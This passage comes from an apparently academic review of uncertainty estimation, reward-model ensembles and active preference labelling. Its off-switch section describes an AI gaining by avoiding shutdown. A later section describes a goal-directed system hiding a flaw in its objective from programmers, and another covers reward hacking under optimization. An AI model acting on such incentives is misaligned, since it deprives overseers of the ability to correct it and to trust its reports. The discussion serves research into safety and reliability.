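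Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the method with a rule that gives "yes" only between two unknown points on a line. If every training case is a "no", the "yes" region must fit inside a single gap between training cases. Suppose the new cases all fall in three gaps, which contain 2, 3 and 40 of them. The learner can abstain on the 40 and answer "no" to the other five, with at most three errors. Even this simple class of rules cannot be learned in the KWIK setting, where cases arrive one at a time.

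The guarantee limits the sum of two shares, the familiar cases on which the system abstains and the new cases it gets wrong. With n labeled cases, n unlabeled ones and a class of VC dimension d, this sum is at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For the rule on a line, where d is 2, keeping the sum to 1% takes roughly 20,000 labeled cases, compared with about 200 for ordinary learning without a distribution shift. A similar guarantee holds even if an adversary who has studied the classifier picks the new cases. In one experiment, a system trained on handwritten lowercase letters received a mixture of lowercase and capitals. It was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

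This only partly escapes the impossibility results. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the system abstains on new cases, so it may answer none of them. The method also assumes realizability, meaning that some rule in the class is always right. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee a total much below 10%, ignoring constants. An agent facing a single unprecedented decision also has no batch of similar cases to compare.

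### Noise to one learner, ignorance to another

A system that could separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty could detect when further labels would be useless. Critics object that the boundary depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which most people treat as pure chance. Someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the same uncertainty is aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining".

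A learner can also treat a consistent difference between groups of raters as noise. Suppose half of all raters find a joke funny, and they are exactly the raters under 40. A learner given only the joke will correctly conclude that more labels of the same kind won't help, and will stop requesting them. A learner also given each rater's age can soon predict every answer. Each has classified its uncertainty correctly, given what it can represent.

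Even with a fixed model, the usual estimates may not measure what researchers want. Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), found that one popular account of the distinction uses "aleatoric" for four different quantities and "epistemic" for three. What a learner usually needs to know is how much its uncertainty would fall with unlimited data:

H(current forecast) − H(forecast after unlimited data)

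BALD only estimates this, and the estimate can be far off. It gave about 0.71 bits for the two models that predicted 95% and 5%. But if raters are evenly split, and both models move to 50% as the labels arrive, the final forecast has the same one bit of entropy as the first, so none of the uncertainty was reducible.

Experiments also show that each kind of estimate can perform tasks meant for the other. Kirchhof and colleagues cite results in which aleatoric estimates identified unfamiliar inputs, supposedly an epistemic task, about as well as epistemic estimates did. Epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among annotators about as well as aleatoric ones did.

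One defense is that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is still useful once a developer has fixed the model's input features. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating both kinds together, keeps the distinction while acknowledging that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. On this reading, a developer can use the estimate to decide whether to buy more labels of the same kind, which is a narrower question than whether any additional information would help.

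Bickford Smith and colleagues propose instead to measure uncertainty as the loss a system expects from its best available action. A query is worth making if it should reduce that loss by enough. Suppose missing a tank incurs a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1. If the chance of a tank is 50%, the best action is to report one, and the expected loss is 0.5. If the chance is 5%, the best action is to report nothing, and the expected loss is again 0.5. The entropy is 1 bit in the first case and about 0.29 bits in the second, but learning the true label would reduce the expected loss by the same amount in both. The researchers add that BALD can still help choose questions, because it approximates how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters.

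This answers the complaint about definitions, but it doesn't help a system whose model leaves out the relevant feature, because the system calculates the expected loss from that same model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* puts this in a third category, ontological uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the variables and model class are adequate.

### When a learner stops asking too soon

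The next argument concerns a system that asks for good reasons and later stops for bad ones. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a robot has an incentive to let its supervisor overrule it. The robot's goal is to benefit the supervisor, but it is uncertain how much a proposed action would do so. It has three options:

- Act without asking.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
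- Propose the action and wait, so that the supervisor can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the supervisor. The table shows the robot's expected result for different levels of confidence that the action is good. The last column is for a supervisor who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

| Robot's confidence | Act without asking | Wait, perfect supervisor | Wait, fallible supervisor |
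|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

Waiting for a perfect supervisor is never worse than acting, and it is better whenever the robot has any doubt. If the supervisor is fallible, waiting is better only while the robot's estimated chance of being wrong is higher than the supervisor's. Not waiting can be sensible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to give an unaccompanied toddler an off switch. A designer could make the robot defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but this would make it less useful.

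A robot's incentive to defer to people fades as it becomes confident, whether or not it is right. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI call this the problem of "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute, illustrates it with an AI that considers three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off. It can now rule out blue paperclips, but it doesn't know which of the other two theories is right, so letting people take over may look better than guessing.

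It would also do better by its own standards to avoid being switched off, find out which theory is right in some other way, and then act on that theory. In the table's first row, a robot that could do this reliably and without losing anything by it would expect 6.0, as much as from waiting for a perfect supervisor and more than from waiting for a fallible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that with other sources the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch and learn from those. An AI may also resist being switched off now if it expects that it will later learn everything it can.

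The worry is that the AI in the example cannot learn the right goal. It can learn only which office supplies to make, although nobody wanted the world filled with any of them. It asks good questions for choosing among its three theories, and it stops asking because no answer could change its plan.

Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the off-switch paper, replied that the example works only because the AI's starting assumptions assign the truth zero probability, which no designer should allow. He argued that an AI that was still uncertain would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that an objective only 0.1% off might still give people 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve without help. Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops exploring when it expects no useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain. He also expects that any learning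 rule people now know how to write will settle on something far from human values.

The post says the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. Russell's reply is convincing if the AI considers the true goal, or something close to it, as a possibility, but this again assumes realizability. More observation may not help either. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a forum discussion of the framework behind the off-switch game, imagines an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI concludes that the user is biased against admitting to a plain taste. The general reason, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026), is that behavior alone can't reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it, so somebody has to supply assumptions about one or the other.

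A system may also have a good reason not to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

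| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs older code immediately and asks only about newer code. More generally, Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant that knows everything its user knows never needs to ask. They also found cases where giving the user more information, or the assistant less, makes the assistant ask less often. An assistant can therefore be silent because asking is unnecessary, and a supervisor with less information may be unable to tell whether that is the reason.

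Another response is to stop relying on uncertainty as the reason to defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of objectives can guarantee that a system accepts correction in a version of this game. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by Paul Christiano to reward deference in training and penalize attempts to avoid shutdown. A system trained this way might keep deferring even after it became confident. A proof about a game can't show whether real training would reliably instill this behavior.

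### Reasons to hide a flaw

All the failures so far can happen in a system that reports its uncertainty as well as it can. Taylor and colleagues raise the possibility that a system with goals of its own might serve them better by concealing a flaw. If programmers discover that a system's objective is wrong, they will want to repair it. A system aware of this has an incentive to hide the defect, because it is unlikely to achieve its current objective if it starts pursuing a different one. A message such as "my training doesn't determine what to do here" could prompt the repair that the system would have reason to avoid.

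The prospect of getting caught doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to stay silent about a flaw. If the programmers find the flaw later, they will repair it, just as they would have if the system had reported it. The system therefore loses nothing under its current objective by waiting, unless being discovered would harm that objective in some other way.

The argument applies only to a system that pursues goals beyond its current answer, understands that people could change those goals, and expects a report to lead to that change. Neither a tank classifier nor a reward model that only scores answers meets these conditions, so the argument doesn't count against most of the uncertainty estimates described so far. It is more relevant to capable language-model agents that report on themselves.

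The experiments on admitting failure suggest simpler reasons for present models' silence. Confusion seems to explain it in OpenAI's confessions work, while Feng and colleagues' small models received equal rewards for admission and silence. But those experiments tested whether models would admit to breaking instructions or failing puzzles, not whether they would hide a flaw in an objective, so the results don't establish how often present models would do that, or whether they would at all.

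Developers can reduce the risk by taking the warning from a source that has no objective affected by the outcome. Bengio and colleagues propose one such source, a predictor that training never rewards for the consequences of its predictions. Keeping a system unaware that people might repair it would be a weaker safeguard, since Taylor and colleagues consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on a system not knowing something it could discover. A separate program that measures data coverage has no objective that a warning could affect, but it still depends on the model it is meant to check if it measures distances in that model's embedding.

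## Do models trained on the same data disagree where the data are silent?

An ensemble can flag a case only if its members disagree about it. Often the members differ only in their random seed, a number that sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. People who rely on ensembles expect different seeds to make the members disagree wherever the labels don't determine the answer, while skeptics expect the members to make the same guess.

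Models that fit the same data can make different predictions where the data are silent. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simple epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference, not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.1 per day if β is 0.2 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.6 and D is 2. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 1.5% in the second.

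An ensemble containing both versions would correctly show that the data don't determine the peak. However, D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecasts depended heavily on the starting value of D used in fitting. If every run started near 10, the forecasts would probably all be close to 15%, and their agreement would reflect the starting point rather than the epidemic.

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their training data, and *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) points out that every member of an ordinary ensemble shares this tendency. If brightness is easier to learn than the shape of a tank, training with a new random seed will probably produce another rule based on brightness. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network have even more in common, because they start with the same features.

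### The early evidence

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted how well it would handle pixelation compared with the others.

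They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, from one pretrained network. The table compares pairs of copies on ordinary ImageNet photos and on ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. The last column is calculated from the other ObjectNet figures. Two copies of BiT agree on 74.7% of the ObjectNet photos, but each is right on only 52.0%, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 22.7%.

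| Classifier | Pairs disagree, ImageNet | Pairs disagree, ObjectNet | Wrong on ObjectNet | Same wrong answer on ObjectNet, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.5% | 50.9% | 74.1% | 23.2% |
| BiT | 9.4% | 25.3% | 48.0% | 22.7% |

Disagreement more than doubled on the unfamiliar photos, so it did serve as a warning. But a second copy of BiT would have repeated almost half of the first copy's errors.

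The pattern also appeared in language models. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early Google language model, five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. All the models did about equally well on a test of how similar two sentences are, but the correlation between their judgments about professions and the share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a related task on pronouns, models with the same pretraining seed tended to have similar gender biases. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would miss the disagreement that comes from pretraining.

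Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles of reward models fine-tuned from a single pretrained language model to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Each member had its own random final layer and trained on a random half of the comparisons. In the main experiment, ensembles of 417-million-parameter models selected 4,096 comparisons for labeling, each time picking the most promising of 16 random candidates. Three selection rules, including one based on the variance among members' predictions, failed to beat random choice by a statistically significant margin.

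To test whether the uncertainty estimates were to blame, Gleave and Irving replaced the human raters with a reward model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the exact probability of each label. They compared the ensemble's variance with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, which explains about 13% of the variation. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared their pretraining, and suggested pretraining several language models instead. They studied only summarization, where random selection may be hard to beat.

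### Changing the pretraining seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues carried out this suggestion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times. That gave them 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to a news article.

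The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. The 25 largest, with three billion parameters each, averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when each had to choose the best of 64 summaries. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same summary, which would happen 1.6% of the time by chance.

| Parameters | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
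|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 58.9% | 30.3% |
| 770 million | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 26.2% |

Choosing the highest-scoring summary also favors summaries that the reward model has overrated. The largest models scored their own choices 2.21 points above an average summary. Models with the same pretraining seed scored the same choices 1.96 points above average, and models with different pretraining seeds scored them 1.68 points above. A model from the same pretraining run therefore revealed less than half as much of the overestimate as a model from a different run.

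Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at intervals during reinforcement learning and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially when the penalty for straying from the original language model was weak. They were also less similar when the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Disagreement grew as the language model moved away from the data, which supports the case for ensembles.

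Ensembles of five also chose better answers than single models did. A larger reward model compared the summary chosen from 64 candidates with one from the original language model. It rated the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single three-billion-parameter model had chosen it, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied the fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with one that varied the pretraining seed. For the assistant, choosing from 32 answers, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

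However, little of this improvement seems to have come from the warning signal. Averaging the five scores alone gave the 90.0%. Subtracting their standard deviation to penalize disagreement gave 89.5%. If disagreement had reliably identified overrated summaries, the penalty should have helped. It did help slightly with the smallest reward models.

With the smallest models, an ensemble can also fail outright. When Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the straying penalty from 0.1 to 0.01, the judge's average score for Reddit summaries fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 with the fine-tuning ensemble, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the pretraining ensemble. With the largest reward models, the scores rose in all three cases. But the judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained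 on those data, showed more reward hacking.

### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained language models wrote. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than rejected ones. After reinforcement learning with the pretraining ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. The news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false. The ensemble prevented none of this, because its members made similar errors.

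Optimization favors answers with such errors because it selects for high scores, whatever the reason. Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the sum of three independent parts: true quality, an error that all the reward models share, and an error specific to that model. Suppose each part follows a bell curve, with equal variance. If we pick the answer that a single model scores highest out of many, then on average only a third of its lead in score over an average answer comes from real quality.

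Averaging five models divides the variance of the individual errors by five, so the real share rises to 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.2), or 45%. With an unlimited number of models it would be 50%, because averaging does not reduce the shared error. Disagreement among the models does not reveal the shared error, since it reflects only their individual errors. In this example, the models disagree no more on average about the winning answer than about any other.

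Real reward models are more complicated, but Eisenstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but too little far from the training data. Optimization can push a language model's answers into those regions, where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way. The researchers suspect that dropout and epistemic neural networks have the same weakness.

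### Why another experiment found larger benefits

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used ensembles of five reward models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. They tried combining the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Both cautious methods prevented reward hacking in best-of-N sampling, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. All three methods improved the final score over a single reward model by up to about 30%, or 75% when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately made wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods prevented reward hacking when combined with a small penalty (0.01) for straying from the original model. Preventing it with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably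 lowered performance.

Disagreement among the ensemble members was a useful signal. With the noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold during training when the language model optimized only their average score, but by only about 20% when the objective also penalized variance.

The ensemble members were no more diverse than those in Eisenstein and colleagues' fine-tuning ensembles, so the larger benefits must have another source. One likely reason is that a seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model both provided the training labels and defined the right answer. If the gold model scored lists too highly, the smaller models would learn to do the same, and a language model that wrote more lists would appear to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and also examined the answers directly, so they could notice faults that a scoring model rewards.

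The deliberate mistakes in the labels probably also favored ensembles. Coste and colleagues found much more disagreement at the start of training when the labels were noisy, which suggests that the individual members made larger errors that an ensemble could average out. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that they trained each language model roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues measured reward during training, when a model might not yet have learned to exploit all the errors it could.

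*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also used a gold model and found that three heads on one shared network did about as well as three separate reward models. This result may mean that separately fine-tuned copies add little diversity.

### Training models to disagree

If members won't disagree on their own, developers can train them to. Lee and colleagues designed a method called DivDis, which gives one network several heads and trains them on labeled cases and on a batch of unlabeled cases from the setting where people will use the system. Training minimizes

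Σ fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

The first term is the usual penalty for getting the labels wrong. MI is mutual information, here how much can be learned about one head's answers on the unlabeled cases from another's. The last term keeps the proportion of each answer a head gives, p(ŷᵢ), close to an expected proportion, p(y), so a head can't differ from the others just by answering "tank" to everything. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

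Mutual information works better than counting disagreements. Suppose the unlabeled photos contain equal numbers of sunny tanks, cloudy tanks, sunny woods and cloudy woods. A head that gave the opposite of the brightness rule's answer would disagree with it on every photo but still rely on brightness. Their mutual information would be one bit, the maximum. The tank rule disagrees with the brightness rule on only half the photos, but neither answer helps to predict the other, so their mutual information is zero. DivDis therefore favors the tank rule. The system then requests labels for the photos on which the heads disagree most and keeps the most accurate head.

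Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photos in which every training waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two scored 34.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and using extra labels to choose its better member raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%. This is strong evidence that both ordinary members relied on the background, although the photos contained enough information to learn the right rule.

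The improvement was much smaller on a real medical problem. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Among patients without a drain, DivDis raised the probability of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one from 71.7% to 73.7%. Lee and colleagues had also chosen the unlabeled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which required already knowing that drains were a misleading clue.

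Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabeled data departed from the ideal mix for the method. DivDis worked best when the misleading clue gave the right answer on half of the unlabeled cases, while D-BAT, a similar method that rewards outright disagreement, worked best when the clue was always wrong.

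The tank example shows why. If the unlabeled photos are all cloudy tanks and sunny woods, the brightness and tank rules disagree on every photo. Their mutual information is one bit, so DivDis penalizes the pair it should find. If the photos are all sunny tanks and cloudy woods, the two rules agree on every photo and neither method can separate them.

Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two heads, and they proved that a set of rules can be very diverse without containing a good one. Suppose two unlabeled photos both show tanks. One rule labels only the first a tank, another labels only the second a tank, and a third labels neither a tank. Each pair of rules agrees on at most one photo, but no rule is right about both. The method also depends on the network tending to learn sensible rules, and using the second-best pretrained network instead of the best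 lowered accuracy by up to 20 points.

### Whether larger models agree more

Kirsch (2024) reports in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that epistemic uncertainty can collapse as models grow. Kirsch proposes that a large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones and averages away their differences. Two large networks can then give nearly the same answer even if the smaller networks inside them disagree.

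Suppose half of the small networks give a case a 95% chance of being a tank and half give it 5%, like the two models in the BALD example. A label is then worth about 0.71 bits. If each large network averages 25 small ones chosen at random, its prediction will usually be within about nine points of 50%, and the apparent value of a label falls to about 0.02 bits. The learner still rates the case as uncertain, but it wrongly classes the uncertainty as aleatoric, so it has no basis for requesting a label.

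Kirsch found this collapse in deliberately built ensembles of ensembles, and a similar one in wider networks, including modern image classifiers. Splitting large networks into diverse smaller ones recovered some of the lost uncertainty, which supports the explanation.

The evidence from reward models is mixed. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, larger reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed less often on the best summary, and agreement among those with different seeds did not consistently rise with size. Gleave and Irving found that ensemble variance tracked error slightly better in larger models. These models had at most three billion parameters, so the trend may not continue.

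Results from 2026 are also mixed. *RewardUQ* attributed the diminishing returns from larger models to overconfidence. Asghari and colleagues found useful disagreement even with a nine-billion-parameter reward model, but they had used fixed random networks to build in diversity. Neither experiment directly tested Kirsch's explanation, and overconfidence can have other causes.

### What agreement is worth

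Models trained on the same data often disagree where the data leave the answer open, but they can also agree on a wrong answer there. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to check a case, though a case may still need checking when the models agree. Disagreement is more informative when the models are pretrained with different seeds. Training them to disagree on unlabeled cases can make it much more informative still, if the competing rules give different answers on those cases. It is unclear how often the largest current models agree on a wrong answer, because most of the direct evidence comes from much smaller ones.

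## Does choosing questions by uncertainty save human labels?

An uncertainty signal saves labels if the cases it picks teach the model more than randomly chosen ones would. Gleave and Irving's ensembles didn't clearly do this for summaries in 2022. Three studies from 2026 used newer language models and reached conclusions that look incompatible. Asghari and colleagues report needing a tenth of the usual labels. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report equal or better results with as little as a sixth of the labels. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent gain over random choice.

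None of the three collected new labels from people. Each used a reward model or another language model in place of a human rater, so any savings are in simulated labels.

### Tenfold measured, thousandfold projected

Asghari and colleagues trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters in four ways, using up to 200,000 prompts with one comparison each:

- **Offline:** The rater compares answers from the original model. The developers then train the reward model, and after that the language model.
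- **Periodic:** The developers repeat this after every 25,600 comparisons, adding new comparisons of answers from the improved model.
- **Online:** Both models learn from every batch of 64 comparisons. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them picked at random.
- **Information-directed:** This is online training, except that the rater compares the two answers on which the reward model's 100 extra heads disagree most.

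The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000, so the measured saving is more than tenfold. The simulated rater that supplied the labels also judged the results.

The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold saving, is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rates and extended both curves until a million well-chosen labels matched a billion offline ones. This extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the number of labels they had and requires the saving to grow 100-fold while the number of well-chosen labels grows only 50-fold.

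Even the tenfold figure reflects more than the value of choosing questions, because the best method differs from offline training in other ways. It used fresh answers throughout, and it added a small positive number to every training signal, which stopped the performance collapse seen in earlier online methods. Comparing the two online versions isolates the effect of question choice. Asghari and colleagues plot this comparison and credit both online learning and question choice with enormous gains, but they don't give a separate factor for each.

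### Pairs with a large gap in quality

Melikidze and colleagues gave each prompt to 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. An epistemic neural network with 20 heads predicted each answer's reward and a range around that prediction, and a selection rule picked two answers to compare. Qwen 3 235B, a large language model, judged the two answers by scoring each from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following.

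They proposed two selection rules. DeltaUCB picks the pair of answers with the largest possible reward gap, measured from the top of one answer's range to the bottom of the other's. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward from each answer's range and picks the answer with the highest draw, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest.

Suppose three answers have these ranges:

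| Answer | Predicted reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0 to 4 |

DeltaUCB pairs A with C, because C could be worth as little as 0. DRTS almost always picks A as the better answer. For the worse answer, it picks B about three quarters of the time and C otherwise. A third rule, InfoMax, uses only uncertainty. It picks the pair whose predicted preference has the widest range, which here is B and C. The label would provide a lot of information about C, but neither answer is likely to be a good example to imitate.

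The preference for large gaps comes from the delta learning hypothesis, an earlier idea that a model learns more from the difference between two answers than from how good either one is. A large gap also makes the label more reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose the worse answer 45% of the time if the true rewards differ by 0.2, but only about 5% of the time if they differ by 3.

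Melikidze and colleagues tested each resulting dataset by fine-tuning Tulu 3, a model with eight billion parameters, and by separately training a reward model. The fine-tuning column shows the average gain on four benchmarks scored from 0 to 1, and the last column shows the gain on RewardBench 2. The team treats differences below 0.008 in the fine-tuning column and below 0.02 in the last column as noise.

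| Selection rule | Judge's score, preferred answer | Judge's score, rejected answer | Fine-tuning gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling (two likely best) | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (no labels) | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

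Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen with DRTS or DeltaUCB beat fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones, using at most one sixth as many labels. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on a complete dataset chosen without active selection.

The table suggests that uncertainty contributed little to the fine-tuning gains. InfoMax, which uses only uncertainty, did worse than random choice. DeltaQwen, which uses neither uncertainty nor labels, did best. It pairs an answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It always compares the same two models, which may explain why its data produced such a poor reward model.

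The advantage for reward models is also less secure than it appears in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, reward models gained an average of 0.277 with DRTS and 0.282 with DeltaUCB, about the same as with random choice in the main run. The repeat may have used settings tuned for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning gains held up better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

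The uncertainty estimates came from heads on a reward model already trained on preference data, and the label count excludes that data. The judge agreed with human annotators on only 62.7% of comparisons in one test, so human labels might have favored a different rule.

### No consistent gain over random choice

Oh and colleagues studied online DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons of answers it writes during training. This makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

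The experiments tested four models with about two to seven billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from three reward models of varying quality and from GPT-5 models. Random and active selection got the same number of labels and 625 training steps, usually with three random seeds. The active method first kept the prompts on which the language model's answers had the highest entropy, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward.

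When GPT-5 supplied the labels, Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting version in 54.7% of comparisons after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge that Oh and colleagues report. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labeling and training, about 20.2 times as long as the nine seconds for random selection. The extra three minutes would be worthwhile if they saved an expert's time, but active selection did not do so consistently here.

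The main exception was Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. Its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points after random selection and hardly changed after active selection when the judge was Beaver, a safety-focused reward model. With DeBERTa, a weaker reward model, accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points after random selection and 0.4 after active selection. Such a collapse can be easy to miss. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, the model's win rate rose above 70% while its average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero.

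Active selection may therefore help to prevent collapse, but three seeds are very few for judging a rare event. The Beaver result has a standard deviation of 15.9 points, about what we would see if one run lost 28 points and the other two barely changed. On general instructions, the pattern sometimes reversed. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points under active selection but gained 1.1 under random selection. With another judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points under both methods.

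### Why the results differ

Different baselines explain part of the conflict. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, while Oh and colleagues compared active with random selection within the same online method. Both results could therefore be right even if choosing questions by uncertainty contributed nothing to the saving.

The signals also measure different things. Entropy measures how varied the language model's answers are. A request for a poem about autumn has countless possible answers, so its entropy is high even if the model has learned exactly what raters like. The formula that Oh and colleagues used also sums over the words of an answer, so prompts that call for long answers tend to rank higher. Their second step uses DPO's implicit reward, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and is therefore zero for every answer when training begins.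 Later, a large gap between two answers' rewards means that the model already strongly favors one answer. An ensemble's disagreement about which answer a rater will choose is much closer to the uncertainty that a label could resolve.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, tested that kind of signal in online DPO. Their language model generates 20 answers to each prompt, and each member of an ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are widely spread, a rater, again a reward model, compares two of the answers. Otherwise, the ensemble supplies the label itself.

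On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method won 15.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, after 31,500 labels. Ordinary online DPO won 12.9% after 64,000 labels, and the most similar earlier active method won 14.2% after 45,300. On Llama-3.2-1B, the active methods' results were too close to tell which was best, although AERO used the fewest labels.

Singhal and colleagues also ran a version that sent the same share of prompts to the rater but chose them at random. Across three seeds on Llama-3.2-1B, choosing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every label budget. This is the cleanest evidence here that choosing by an epistemic signal works better than choosing at random. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the value of good questions, because the ensemble in the random version had to label prompts on which its members disagreed, and some of the difference may come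 from bad automatic labels.

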